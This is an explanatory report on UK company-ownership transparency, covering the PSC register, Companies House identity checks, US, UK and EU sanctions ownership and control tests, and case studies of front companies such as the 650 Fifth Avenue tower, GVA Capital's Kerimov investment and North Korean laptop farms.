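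About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative of the company could have supplied them. At such a bank, Ms Reed could open Alder's account with her own passport and would not have to lie about Mr Voss.

### What people filed when nobody checked

The early PSC register contained some obviously false entries. Findley and colleagues mention a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. These entries are embarrassing, but plausible false names do more harm because they are harder to spot.

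The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to question and remove information. By 31 March 2026, according to its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), Companies House had removed 95,200 addresses of PSCs and 119,000 addresses of company officers, and had edited 77,900 incorporation documents to remove personal details used without consent. These figures indicate how much bad data the register held, but not how many companies named the wrong controller, because a company can give Ms Reed's correct address and still leave out Mr Voss.

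The Register of Overseas Entities, which opened in August 2022, covers foreign companies and other bodies that own land in the UK. They have to report their beneficial owners, and those that don't comply cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against their property. This gives the controller an incentive to file, which the PSC register does not. By March 2026, 33,140 entities had registered. Companies House had issued 445 penalties, worth £23 million, for failing to register, though it later reversed, waived or wrote off 144 of them.

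These figures are also counts of filings, so they don't show whether the named owners are the real ones. Trusts are another gap, because the public register names the trustee but not the people behind the trust. Anyone has been able to apply for the missing information since August 2025. Companies House had received 27 applications and approved eight by March 2026.

### How identity verification works

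On 18 November 2025 the UK began to require directors and people with significant control (PSCs) to prove who they are. The process has four steps for Ms Reed.

1. She proves her identity. Companies House's *Making identity verification simple, secure and trusted* (2025) lists three ways to do this through the government: an app, security questions online, or a visit to a Post Office with photo identification. She can also use an authorised corporate service provider, a registered agent such as an accountant.
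2. She receives a personal code that belongs only to her.
3. She gives the code, with a statement that she has verified her identity, for each company role she holds.
4. Alder confirms that its directors have verified when it files its annual confirmation statement. It can't file the statement until they all have.

Verifying identity with the app takes less than two and a half minutes on average, and Companies House accepts a biometric passport from any country. New directors have to verify their identity before they take office. Existing directors had a year to do so, and their deadline depended on their company's next confirmation statement.

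### The first year

ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports Companies House figures correct to 11 November 2026. People had verified their identities for 12.18 million appointments, or 83 per cent of all those on the register. An appointment is a role, so someone who is both director and PSC of three companies counts six times. The figures also show that 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4 per cent were in the compliance or enforcement process.

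The registrar also said better detection had stopped more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form a company. It is hard to know how many came from hidden controllers and how many from ordinary fraudsters.

On 16 September 2026, magistrates in London fined three directors in the first convictions for breaking the verification rules. According to Mondaq (2026), one had taken part in board decisions and signed accounts for about nine months after her verification deadline, and was fined £166. Her fellow director had verified his identity but was fined £307, partly because he let her continue to act as a director. The third, from a different company, was fined £80. All three were also convicted over a late confirmation statement, and each had to pay costs and a surcharge.

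Courts have separately convicted 131 defendants of failing to file confirmation statements, treating unverified identity as an aggravating factor. The fines totalled £32,745, an average of £250 each. Philip Croshaw of Sark could charge more than that for fronting a single company, so fines of this size would not have put him out of business. Prosecution may matter more to people with a reputation to protect, and Brodies' *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026) notes that persistent failure could lead to disqualification.

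### Did the checks change behaviour?

Many companies changed their entries just as the checks began. In the week before 18 November 2025, Companies House accepted 18,500 changes to directors, 68 per cent more than a year earlier. In the fortnight after that date it accepted 18,200 changes to people with significant control, an increase of 96 per cent. Applications to close companies rose by 24 per cent over the following months. Companies House thinks the new rules prompted people to review their details. Some fronts may have resigned to avoid showing a passport, but we can't tell from the figures whether the real controllers took their places or found other fronts who were willing to show one.

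The software company Shareflo looked for directors who could not verify their identities. According to Realtid's *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* (2026), Shareflo examined about 3 million active private companies and counted those whose confirmation statements were between one month and a year late. There were 56,710 on 1 September 2026, 139 per cent more than a year before. Just under 39,000 were still late on 19 September. After Shareflo removed companies whose directors had verified their identities for another company, 33,675 were left, or about 1 per cent of the companies it examined.

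Shareflo suspects that some of these directors don't exist or are not who they claim to be, noting that the companies had a year's warning and had filed on time the year before. But a company would also be late if its director was real and never got round to verifying, so 33,675 is closer to an upper limit on this kind of fraud among the late filers than to an estimate of it. The method also can't detect a company like Alder, whose director is a real person and files on time.

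### What a verified name proves

When Ms Reed verifies her identity and links it to Alder, she shows that she exists and has agreed to appear as its director. None of the steps establishes who decides what Alder buys or whom it pays. She can complete them all honestly while Mr Voss continues to send her instructions. Luther Denis in the Seychelles could do the same if he had a biometric passport. Companies House lists front directors among the common forms of abuse.

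Mr Voss has to verify his identity only if he is a person with significant control (PSC), and Companies House will expect this only if someone reports him as one. If Alder states that it has no PSC, or Ms Reed names herself as the PSC, Companies House has no sign that anyone is missing. If Alder does name him and he does not verify, he commits an offence, but Alder and Ms Reed do not. As of November 2026, Brodies knew of no publicised action against an individual PSC.

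The personal code also doesn't prove who runs a company. Companies House tells people that they may need to share it with someone they trust to file for them. Ms Reed could give hers to Mr Voss, who could then file documents that carry her code. A liquidator who relied on those filings would wrongly conclude that she ran the company, when in fact he did.

Verification still makes hiding harder. A controller can no longer put an invented person on the board of a new company without defeating the check, or easily use a stranger's name without their knowledge. He needs a real accomplice, who may charge more, talk to investigators or turn disloyal. The code also ties one person's appointments together, so a modern Mr Croshaw could not easily spread his companies over several spellings of his name.

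Both the register and the identity checks depend on the register's security. In March 2026 the campaign group Tax Policy Associates revealed a flaw in the Companies House website that exposed private details and made it possible to hijack companies. City AM's *Companies House disciplined over 100 staff for compliance breaches* (2026) reports that an update in October 2025, the month before identity checks became compulsory, had let users view and change other companies' details. Companies House said nobody had gained access to passwords or passports.

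Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* rightly points out that most people on the register are honest, so headline figures showing millions of successful checks reveal little about the small number who are not. The FATF will probably examine this when it evaluates the UK in 2027.

### Who is still outside the checks

People who deliver documents to Companies House did not have to verify their identity in the first year. Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification* (2026) reported in March that the government had postponed this requirement to November 2026 at the earliest. Once it applies, outside firms that file for a company will also have to be registered agents under anti-money-laundering supervision. Until then, Mr Voss can file Alder's documents without anyone checking his identity.

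Limited partnerships, which made up most of the firms in the Seychelles investigation, will have to give the names and dates of birth of their individual partners and file a yearly confirmation statement, but these rules are not yet in force either. According to HSF Kramer's *UK government updates ECCTA implementation timeline*, the remaining changes are expected to continue into 2028.

Corporate directors, which the law still allows alongside a human one, are also hard to verify because a company's identity can't be checked by comparing a face with a passport. Checking a company means checking the people who act for it, and they may be nominees too.

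### What gatekeepers can add

A bank knows things that a registry doesn't, such as who logs in, who phones about a late payment and where the money goes. UK banks and other gatekeepers must tell Companies House if they find a material difference between what they learn about a customer's ownership and what the PSC register records. These discrepancy reports can expose a careless controller who tells the bank and the registrar different stories. But if Ms Reed tells both that she owns Alder, the bank has nothing to report until the payments make it suspicious.

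Formation agents could ask Ms Reed why she wants the company and who is paying for it. Some now also do the identity checks. By March 2026, registered agents had verified 783,000 people, and Companies House had suspended 74 agents and removed another 56. An agent who is helping to conceal the real owner can use the identity check as part of the concealment.

Others have operated without the required supervision. In January 2026 the High Court closed three connected firms that had helped register thousands of UK companies, mostly for clients in China. The Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, found more than 8,500 companies at one address in South Croydon. In June the court closed two more firms, which had registered over 4,300 companies between them and could show no evidence of anti-money-laundering checks.

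Numbers like these stand out when somebody compares entries, which investigators now do routinely. Companies House's *Collaborating with the Insolvency Service to tackle economic crime* (2025) describes how the two agencies analyse directors, addresses and filings together to find links between seemingly unrelated companies. In one case, five companies shared office addresses and directors or shareholders, and had filed false accounts showing turnovers of up to £642 million. Since September 2026 Companies House has also had access to the National Fraud Database, where banks and other organisations share intelligence, according to Biometric Update's *Companies House gains access to UK’s National Fraud Database* (2026).

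This approach has an advantage over a declaration because it doesn't rely on anyone's honesty about who is in control. The results so far are modest. In the year to March 2026 Companies House shared intelligence or made referrals on 231 cases, which led to 19 investigations, and the courts wound up five active companies it had referred.

It also works best against people involved with many companies. A shared address leads first to the agent who rents it out, and investigators need the agent's files to go further. Alder has one director, who holds no other directorships, and it trades from its own warehouse. Its entry would look much like any other small business's, and an investigator would have no reason to pick it out unless Ms Reed lent her name to other companies.

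## When sanctions law treats a company as belonging to a listed person

If the UK or the United States put Mr Voss on a sanctions list, Alder's bank would have a strong reason to find out whether he owned or controlled the company. But Alder itself would not be on the list. If sanctions applied only to listed names, he could go on buying, selling and borrowing through Alder, and the bank could help him without breaking any rule.

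Governments extend sanctions to some companies they have never listed, based on who owns or controls them. The United States relies mainly on ownership, while UK and EU law also cover control.

### Designation and the asset freeze

A government designates someone by putting their name on a sanctions list. Under the UK's Russia regulations, a minister who has reasonable grounds to suspect that a person has been involved in destabilising Ukraine can designate them without a court conviction. The minister can also designate anyone who acts on that person's behalf or at their direction, so Ms Reed could be listed too.

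A designated person still owns his property, but nobody may deal with it or pay him without a licence from the Treasury. Under regulation 12, which Mr Justice Foxton set out in the High Court's *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA & Anor* (2023), anyone who makes funds available to a designated person, directly or indirectly, commits an offence if they know or have reasonable cause to suspect that they are doing so. The rules apply to everyone in the UK, and to British nationals and UK companies anywhere.

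The same regulation treats a payment to a company that he owns or controls as an indirect payment to him. Regulation 11(7), quoted by Maritime London (2023), extends the freeze to that company's assets by treating them as if they were his. Alder still owns the money in its account, but the bank has to freeze it.

### The 50 percent rule

Under the *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), a company is blocked, the American term for frozen, if blocked persons own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly.

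The guidance adds together the stakes of different blocked persons. If Mr Voss and another blocked person each own 25 per cent of Alder, their stakes total 50 per cent and Alder is blocked. That holds even though neither of them could run the company alone, and even if they are rivals who never vote the same way.

OFAC applies the test at each level of a chain of companies. Suppose Mr Voss owns 50 per cent of company A, and A owns 50 per cent of company B. His half of A makes A itself a blocked person, and because A owns half of B, B is blocked too. The EU, by contrast, multiplies the percentages for its beneficial-ownership registers, which would give Mr Voss only 25 per cent of B.

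Direct and indirect stakes are also added together. If A owned only 40 per cent of B, and Mr Voss held another 10 per cent of B himself, B would still be blocked. But if he held 49 per cent of A, A would not be blocked and its shares in B would not count towards the total. B would then not be blocked even if A owned all of it, although Mr Voss's economic share of B would have risen from 25 to 49 per cent.

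This makes the rule easy to avoid. If Mr Voss owns all of Alder and expects to be designated, he can sell 51 per cent to a business partner who is not on any list. Alder is then not automatically blocked, even if the partner still takes Mr Voss's advice on everything. OFAC warns Americans to be careful with such companies because it may designate them later. Americans are also barred from dealing with Mr Voss through an intermediary, so an American supplier who negotiates with him and invoices Alder is taking a risk.

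The sale has to come early enough, because OFAC does not recognise an unauthorised transfer of blocked property that is in the United States or held by an American. If Mr Voss is already on the list when he sells shares that an American broker holds for him, and he has no authorisation, OFAC would still count the shares as his.

### Sales that OFAC ignores

The sale must also be real. Under OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), property stays blocked if a blocked person gives it up on paper but keeps his interest in it. In one example, an oligarch moved his private jet into a trust for his wife, who was not under sanctions, and kept flying in it.

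The guidance lists warning signs. Most would be familiar to a court examining a nominee arrangement:

- a price that no independent buyer and seller would have agreed;
- a buyer who is a relative or close associate, or who knows nothing about the business;
- a transfer with no clear purpose, or one shortly before or after the designation;
- needlessly complicated ownership through secretive jurisdictions;
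- a former owner who still helps to manage or use the property;
- vague answers, or none, to questions about his role.

No single sign is decisive, and a sale to an unrelated buyer at market value suggests that the transfer was genuine. An English court can find a sham under *Snook* only if all the parties intended to mislead. OFAC's approach depends on whether the blocked person kept an interest, so it could still treat the company as blocked even if the buyer acted in good faith.

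The Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company, Sentimare, to four Liechtenstein foundations, each for the benefit of one of his young children. The United States had designated him in December 2022, and in June 2024 it designated Sentimare and the foundations because he controlled them. Before the June designations, however, OFAC had already concluded that he kept an interest in the foundations, and it had stopped their money from moving through American banks.

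The guidance isn't legally binding, and it suggests using the warning signs when there is information that a blocked person had a "prior, documented interest" in the property. It is useful against an owner who sells just before his designation, but less useful against Mr Voss if Ms Reed has held the Alder shares from the start, because there is no sale to examine. He may still own them indirectly, for instance through a secret declaration of trust, and Alder would then be blocked. If he has no stake and she obeys him out of loyalty, the 50 percent rule doesn't apply to Alder.

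### The UK's control test

Under regulation 7 of *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, a company is treated as belonging to a listed person if either of two conditions is met. The first is met if that person holds more than 50 per cent of the company's shares or votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of its board. A schedule deals with nominees and chains of companies, much as the rules for the PSC register do.

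The second condition is met if it is reasonable to expect that the person could, if he chose, get the company's affairs run as he wishes "in most cases or in significant respects, by whatever means". This is easier to meet than the definition of a shadow director, which requires a board that habitually followed instructions. A bank or court applying the second condition predicts whether the person could get his way, so evidence of past orders helps but isn't essential.

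Foxton traced the wording to broadcasting law. The Broadcasting Act 1990 restricted who could hold a licence, and its original definition recognised control without a controlling interest only if that control came from shares or voting power. Parliament replaced the definition in 2003 because the government thought people could too easily arrange their affairs to fall outside it while keeping control in practice. The replacement has since become standard in UK sanctions regulations.

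The table compares the two countries' tests, assuming that both have designated Mr Voss.

| Mr Voss's link to Alder | US 50 percent rule | UK regulation 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Owns exactly 50% | Blocked | Not met by shares alone |
| Owns 25%; another designated person owns 25% | Blocked | Not met by shares alone |
| Owns 50% of a company that owns 50% of Alder | Blocked | Not met by shares alone |
| Owns 49%; the other shareholders vote as he tells them | Not automatically blocked | Met |
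| Owns nothing; Ms Reed does as he tells her | Not automatically blocked | Met |

In the first three cases, Alder could still meet the UK test if Mr Voss controlled it in some other way. The American test therefore covers some companies that no designated person controls, and the British test covers some that no designated person owns.

Regulation 7 applies only to companies and other bodies, so, as Foxton pointed out, it does not cover individuals who can be expected to do what a designated person wants. If a customer pays Ms Reed personally instead of Alder, the authorities have to show in some other way that the money was indirectly for Mr Voss.

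### Whether a president controls every company

The second condition has no obvious limit, and the Court of Appeal showed how far it might extend in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023). Russian banks had sued Boris Mints and others in London in 2019 for about US$850 million, according to the court's press summary. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the defendants asked the court to stop the case, arguing that an English court could not order anyone to pay a designated person.

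The UK had not designated National Bank Trust, one of the claimants. But Russia's central bank owned almost all of it, and the UK had designated both President Putin and the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina. The defendants said one or both of them controlled National Bank Trust.

The trial judge, Mrs Justice Cockerill, held that control through political office did not count, because she feared that Putin might otherwise be treated as controlling every company in Russia. On appeal, the banks' barrister argued that the defendants' reading would freeze the assets of all Russian companies, though only about 160 had been on the list at the time of her judgment. He added that an unlisted company could not apply for release, because only a designated person can challenge a designation, so these companies would have to rely on Putin to challenge his own.

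Sir Julian Flaux, with whom the other two judges agreed, thought the regulation's words "by whatever means" were too clear to allow an exception. He accepted the defendants' description of a controller as someone who "calls the shots". It made no difference whether that person did so as a shareholder, a president or a company director. If this meant that Putin controlled everything in Russia, then in the judge's view ministers had caused it by designating him without thinking through the consequences, and they and Parliament could change the regulations.

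The defendants still lost, because the judges held that a court can give judgment for a designated person. The regulations did not clearly take away the right to a decision. The judges therefore did not need to decide who controlled National Bank Trust, so their remarks on control were obiter, meaning that they do not bind later judges. Remarks from three appeal judges do, however, carry a good deal of weight.

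Flaux's refusal to make exceptions helps against ordinary hidden controllers. During the hearing, the judges raised the case of an oligarch who gives away his assets but still runs everything, and suggested that the regulation must be meant to catch him. An exception for people who exercise control through an office would have let him avoid the regulation by taking a job at the company and claiming that he was only doing his job.

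### Later judges narrow the test

Foxton had to deal with the remarks about Putin six weeks later. Litasco, a Swiss oil trader owned by the Russian company Lukoil, had sold Nigerian crude to a Senegalese company, Der Mond, which still owed it more than €44 million in March 2022. Der Mond argued, among other reasons for not paying, that a designated person controlled Litasco.

Der Mond first suggested Vagit Alekperov, Lukoil's founder, as the person in control. The UK had designated him in April 2022, and he had stepped down the same month. The evidence was that he owned 8.5 per cent of Lukoil, and Der Mond could not show that he still ran it. Foxton called the suggestion "pure speculation".

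Der Mond also argued that Putin controlled Litasco. Foxton was willing to assume that Putin could take over the company or its assets whenever he liked, without any legal or practical obstacle in Russia. But Foxton thought regulation 7 was about "existing influence" over a company's affairs, not a situation that someone has the power to create. Otherwise Putin would arguably control companies he had never heard of. National Bank Trust was different because the state owned it, and the defendants in that case had produced evidence that the central bank worked as an arm of the government.

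Foxton also reasoned that, because Regulation 12 is meant to keep money from designated people, the important question was whether Putin could decide how Litasco used Der Mond's payment. Nobody had produced evidence that he could. Debevoise's *Third Time Lucky?* (2023) concludes that a hypothetical right to control a company is unlikely to be enough.

This reading has to fit the words "if P chose to", which suggest that a person can control a company without using his power. It does fit if the power already exists. An undated resignation letter from Ms Reed would probably count as existing power, as it would for the PSC register, even if Mr Voss has never used it, but a plan to buy out Alder's shareholders next year would not. The Russian state's power to seize a company is harder to classify, because it exists now and Putin could use it at once, but Foxton's approach excludes it until Putin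 has some actual hold over the company.

The government took a similar position two days after the judgment, in guidance that *Cos. Must Monitor Sanctions Regime As Law Remains Unclear* (Ruck, Naylor and Skilton, 2023) dates to 17 November. In the passage reproduced by Comsure, the government said it did not consider that Putin controlled every entity in the Russian economy "merely by virtue of his occupation of the Russian Presidency". Showing control of a private company required sufficient evidence in each case.

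In *Hellard v Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024), the bankruptcy trustees of the Russian banker Anatoly Motylev needed to know whether sanctions affected their dealings with failed Russian banks that were among his creditors. The judge, Sir Anthony Mann, distinguished control that a person has now, in law or in practice, from control that he might gain in the future. He found too little evidence that Putin controlled the banks.

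These decisions make the widest reading of *Mints* unlikely to prevail, but the Court of Appeal has not withdrawn it. Trustees in a set of bankruptcies were still worried about it in 2025, when they had money to distribute to National Bank Trust itself. A judgment on The National Archives website describes a proposal to send the money to the law firm Steptoe, which had its own duty to comply with sanctions and could use a licence to put the money towards the bank's legal costs in other cases.

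Regulation 7 has not been amended to settle the point. *Applying UK Sanctions to group structures* (Steinmetz, 2026) calls working out who is in charge "a highly factual exercise for which there are no shortcuts".

### The EU position and companies that shut out their owner

EU sanctions also cover ownership and control. The EU Council's guidance sets the ownership threshold at about half of the company. The signs of control it lists include the power to appoint or remove most of the board and the right to use the company's assets.

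Mr Justice Bright, an English judge, examined the EU rules in *LLC EuroChem North-West-2 v Société Générale* in 2025. According to Steinmetz, he found a rebuttable presumption in EU law that a designated person who owns or controls a company also controls all its assets, including those of its subsidiaries. The company can still receive money if it proves that the designated person won't use or benefit from it. It might do this by showing that it has removed him from daily operations and blocked his access to its accounts.

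This matters to the employees and creditors of a company whose majority shareholder has been designated, because the EU approach gives the company a way to keep trading if its directors really have excluded him from control. British law may do the same, because the Court of Appeal said in *Mints* that Parliament meant to continue the EU regime without changing its substance. But Steinmetz notes that neither the UK regulations nor the official guidance mentions a presumption. The words "owned or controlled" in regulation 7 suggest that a 60 per cent shareholding is enough even if its owner has no say. No court has yet decided the point.

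Section 44 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 gives some protection to a bank, or anyone else, that mistakenly withholds a payment in the reasonable belief that sanctions require it. Steinmetz warns that this belief may be hard to defend if the evidence clearly shows that the designated owner can't access the money.

### The Commerce Department's affiliates rule

The US Commerce Department adopted an ownership test for exports in September 2025. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that exporters may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. Before the ownership test, a listed company could set up a subsidiary that its listing did not automatically cover.

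The affiliates rule extends the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* says that BIS modelled the test on OFAC's. The rule adds listed parties' stakes together, so it covers a company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another. It also applies down chains of ownership. Control through board seats or management rights is not enough. The rule also covers companies owned by parties on the military end-user list or by people designated under some of OFAC's programmes.

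Under this rule, an exporter who knows that a listed party has a stake in a customer, but can't find out whether it reaches 50 per cent, is not allowed to assume that it doesn't. The exporter has to resolve the question, obtain a licence or establish that an exception applies. A customer that hides the size of the stake may therefore lose the sale. But this requirement applies only if the exporter knows about the stake, and a nominee can conceal it entirely.

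The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, which in return suspended its new export controls on rare earths. Baker McKenzie notes that the suspension applied to companies from every country. It was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on that day BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it until 10 January 2027. The two governments had extended the truce to the same date. The rule will return then unless BIS acts again. OFAC's 50 percent rule has applied throughout.

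### Certainty and reach

Sanctions work mainly through banks and traders, who have to decide within hours or days whether to make a payment. They don't have the weeks a judge can spend working out who controlled a company, and the 50 percent rule gives them a number to check. A clear rule is also fairer. The Treasury can fine someone in the UK £1 million or half the value of the payment even if they had no idea that they were breaking sanctions, so people should be able to work out what the law forbids.

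The number is equally useful to Mr Voss, because he can work out from it how many shares to sell. But if he honestly sells 51 per cent of Alder, the buyer can outvote him and is entitled to most of the dividends, so the sanctions have at least taken the company away from him. He keeps it only if the buyer secretly obeys him, and then the price, the timing of the sale and his relationship with the buyer may reveal the arrangement.

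Under a control test, no shareholding is small enough to be safe in itself, so the listed person has to stop giving orders or hide them better. The test also makes mistakes more likely in both directions. The bank can see a shareholder register and some payments, but it can't tell from them whether Ms Reed obeys anyone. It may face a penalty if it wrongly pays Alder, while section 44 will probably protect it if it wrongly refuses, as long as its belief was reasonable. A cautious bank will therefore refuse, and an innocent company whose Russian founder left years ago may be unable to pay its staff while it waits for a licence.

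Other people can also use an uncertain test for their own purposes. In *Mints* and *Litasco*, the defendants argued for a wide meaning of control, though neither group was trying to enforce sanctions. The *Mints* defendants wanted to stop a lawsuit, and those in *Litasco* owed tens of millions of euros for oil they had already received.

The American system is meant to combine the benefits of both tests. Private businesses apply the 50 percent rule, and the Treasury can deal with control by designating particular companies, as it did with Sentimare. This spares banks from judging who obeys whom, but designation is slow. The Treasury designated Sentimare 18 months after Potanin himself, although OFAC had intervened earlier to stop payments. The sham guidance now returns some of that judgment to banks, since they can no longer accept a sale to a relative without further inquiry. The law firm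 Davis Polk argues that the guidance erodes the 50 percent rule.

The UK test is better suited to a controller like Mr Voss, who may own nothing, and courts in later cases have removed much of its absurdity by requiring influence that already exists. Under the American rule, the Treasury would have to discover Alder and designate it by name. Mr Voss could then have Ms Reed form another company the same week, and the Treasury would have to find and designate that one too.

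## How front companies are used to evade sanctions, and what exposed them

The Treasury can designate a company like Alder only after somebody works out who is behind it. That can take years, even when the hidden owner has a share in a Manhattan skyscraper.

### The tower on Fifth Avenue

Before Iran's 1979 revolution, a charitable foundation that the Shah controlled built a 36-storey office tower at 650 Fifth Avenue in New York. The new government took over the foundation, which is now the Alavi Foundation. A decade later, according to Courthouse News, the foundation and a company called Assa formed a partnership to hold the building and reduce the owners' American taxes.

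Alavi held 60 per cent of the partnership, and Assa Corporation, a New York company with a parent company in Jersey, held the other 40 per cent. Assa and its parent ultimately belonged to Bank Melli, which the Iranian state owns. According to the New York prosecutors' announcement, *SDNY announces recovery of hundreds of millions of dollars for victims* (IRS, 2026), Iran's central bank and the offices of its president and prime minister helped plan this structure.

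The United States imposed broad sanctions on Iran in 1995, and Bank Melli formally gave up Assa. Prosecutors alleged that the bank kept its stake through a chain of straw owners. They said the building's owners had concealed this and helped to send the bank tens of millions of dollars in income from the building through Assa.

In October 2008 the prosecutors asked a court to confiscate the bank's interest, and a year later they extended the claim to the whole building. Hundreds of victims of terrorist attacks, who held unpaid court judgments against Iran, also sued to collect the money from Assa's property. In their announcement, the prosecutors credited tax investigators, the FBI and the New York police with the investigation, but didn't explain what first led the investigators to the building.

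In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York found no real dispute that Bank Melli had owned and controlled Assa, a front company, after 1995. Assa lost its own appeal in August 2019, in *Kirschenbaum v. Assa Corp*. Wesley (2019), the judge who wrote that ruling, asked whether Iran had exercised "significant and repeated control" over Assa's daily operations. A state might do this by using a company's property as its own, or by making it seek political approval for ordinary business decisions. Wesley thought that Assa easily met the test, so the victims could take its property.

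The case against Alavi depended on what the foundation had known about its partner. In 2013 the trial judge ruled against both Alavi and Assa, and Justice Department lawyers expected the largest terrorism-related forfeiture ever. The appeals court set aside the ruling against Alavi in 2016, finding too little evidence that the foundation knew who its partner really was (International Chamber of Commerce, 2016). In June 2017 a jury decided that Alavi had known, but the appeals court overturned that verdict as well (Stempel, 2019, *U.S. Verdict Allowing Seizure of Iran-linked Manhattan Skyscraper is Overturned*).

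After nearly eleven years, the government had established who controlled Assa, but not whether Assa's partner of thirty years had known. A creditor who alleges a sham under English law has similar trouble proving what both parties intended.

The remaining parties settled in January 2025, and the victims are to receive $318 million. The first $129 million arrived in March 2026, and the rest is due within three years, with interest. The partnership and its majority partner are dissolving, and a new entity is taking over the building, which prosecutors had hoped to sell for as much as $1 billion.

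### Suleiman Kerimov's nephew

In 2016 GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, was looking for investors in a company that made sensors for self-driving cars. ICIJ's *Venture capital firm hit with $216 million penalty for ‘egregious’ violations* (2025) identifies the company as Luminar. GVA's senior managers visited the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov at his estate in France and showed him prototypes over several days, and he agreed to invest. From then on they dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on the wishes of "the Investor". This account comes from OFAC (2025), which investigated the firm.

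Kerimov's $20 million reached GVA through Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership. By the end of 2018 Prosperity belonged to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which belonged to Heritage Trust, formed in Delaware in 2017. OFAC concluded that the trust existed to hold Kerimov's American assets and that he kept an interest in it.

The United States sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018 because he was a Russian government official. GVA asked lawyers what this meant for the investment. They advised that Prosperity was not blocked, because no listed person owned half of it on paper. OFAC considers this advice wrong. The lawyers also warned that no sale or transfer could involve Kerimov, even indirectly, but GVA continued to consult his nephew.

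The attempted sale in 2019 shows how the arrangement worked. The trust had an American fiduciary, a professional who had to approve any sale. GVA sent the proposed terms to Gadzhiev for his opinion before sending them to the fiduciary, then asked Gadzhiev to help get a decision. The fiduciary rejected the sale. OFAC counted this as one of four breaches. The others were a transfer of the stake in 2018, another attempted sale in 2020 and an attempt to distribute the shares in 2021, when the investment was worth about $436 million.

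In April 2021 OFAC learned that someone was about to transfer shares in an American company, allegedly for the benefit of a blocked person. It has not named its source. Investigators traced ownership of the shares to Heritage Trust, and in June 2022 OFAC froze the trust's assets, worth about $1.3 billion. OFAC says the freeze stopped the assets from leaving the country.

Much of the evidence was in GVA's own files. After receiving a subpoena in June 2021, the firm handed over about 173 documents and certified that its response was complete. It produced around 1,300 more after OFAC notified it of a possible penalty in September 2023. Also in 2023, GVA stated in a court filing that Kerimov had "installed" Gadzhiev to manage the investment. OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the legal maximum, including just under $2 million for the late documents.

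The size of the penalty reflects what GVA knew. Its managers had met the real investor, whereas a bank that saw only Prosperity's ownership papers might have made an honest mistake. OFAC warned that people with such knowledge cannot rely on someone else's name on the papers.

Kuncha Kerimova, who set up Heritage Trust, disputes OFAC's account of it. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025) reports that she sued for the trust's release, arguing that she created it to share her wealth with her grandchildren and other descendants. The trust agreement expressly bars Kerimov from receiving anything. Such a clause might appear in either an honest family trust or a carefully disguised one, so the trust's investment history is probably better evidence than its wording. OFAC said it had relied on both the investment history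 and the wording.

Kerimova also complained that she had no clear way to challenge the freeze, because OFAC had never put the trust itself on its sanctions list. The banks in *Mints* made a similar point about unlisted companies in Britain. If OFAC is wrong about who benefits from a trust, innocent relatives can lose access to their money for years.

The freeze also affected Luminar, a company GVA had approached Kerimov to fund. By February 2026 Luminar was restructuring in a Texas bankruptcy court and wanted to cancel Kerimov's ownership rights. Global Sanctions' *US company seeks OFAC licence to continue with restructuring* (2026) reports that Luminar needed OFAC's permission because the blocking order covered 5 per cent of the interests in its parent company's shares.

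### North Korean workers on American payrolls

GVA's managers knew who their investor was, but the American companies that hired North Korean programmers saw only a name, some documents and the work delivered online.

North Korea has its IT workers apply for remote jobs in the United States under Americans' names. US officials say the wages help to pay for the country's weapons programmes. The employer believes it has hired an American and sends a work laptop to an American address. A paid helper receives the laptop and connects it so that the worker can use it from abroad. Investigators call a home full of these laptops a laptop farm.

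The hidden worker relies on two people. One is the American whose identity the worker uses, who often knows nothing about it. The other is the resident who provides the address and knows that the worker is somewhere else. Ms Reed fills both roles at Alder, because she lends her name and does the paperwork.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million for her and North Korea. The public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that the scheme used 68 stolen identities and that the employers included a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. Workers also tried and failed to get jobs at two government agencies, including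 Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

Chapman looked after the laptops, installed remote-access software and filled in identity forms, according to Fortune (2025). She charged $176,850, about 1 per cent of what the scheme earned. The judge ordered her to pay the same amount and to forfeit $284,000 that was meant for the North Koreans. An official quoted by WYSU said that the regime could not succeed without willing Americans like her.

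A Justice Department photograph in The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* shows laptops stored at Chapman's home, with notes naming the company and the identity that went with each machine. She could hardly have kept track of so many workers without the notes, but they also gave investigators a list matching the false employees with their employers.

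Two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, used front companies as well as laptops. The Justice Department says they and their associates used the identities of at least 80 people to place workers at more than 100 American companies, and made more than $5 million for North Korea. The scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024. Kejia Wang, who managed the American side, travelled to China in 2023 to meet his contacts, one of whom he knew was from North Korea. He later supervised at least five people who kept hundreds of computers in their homes.

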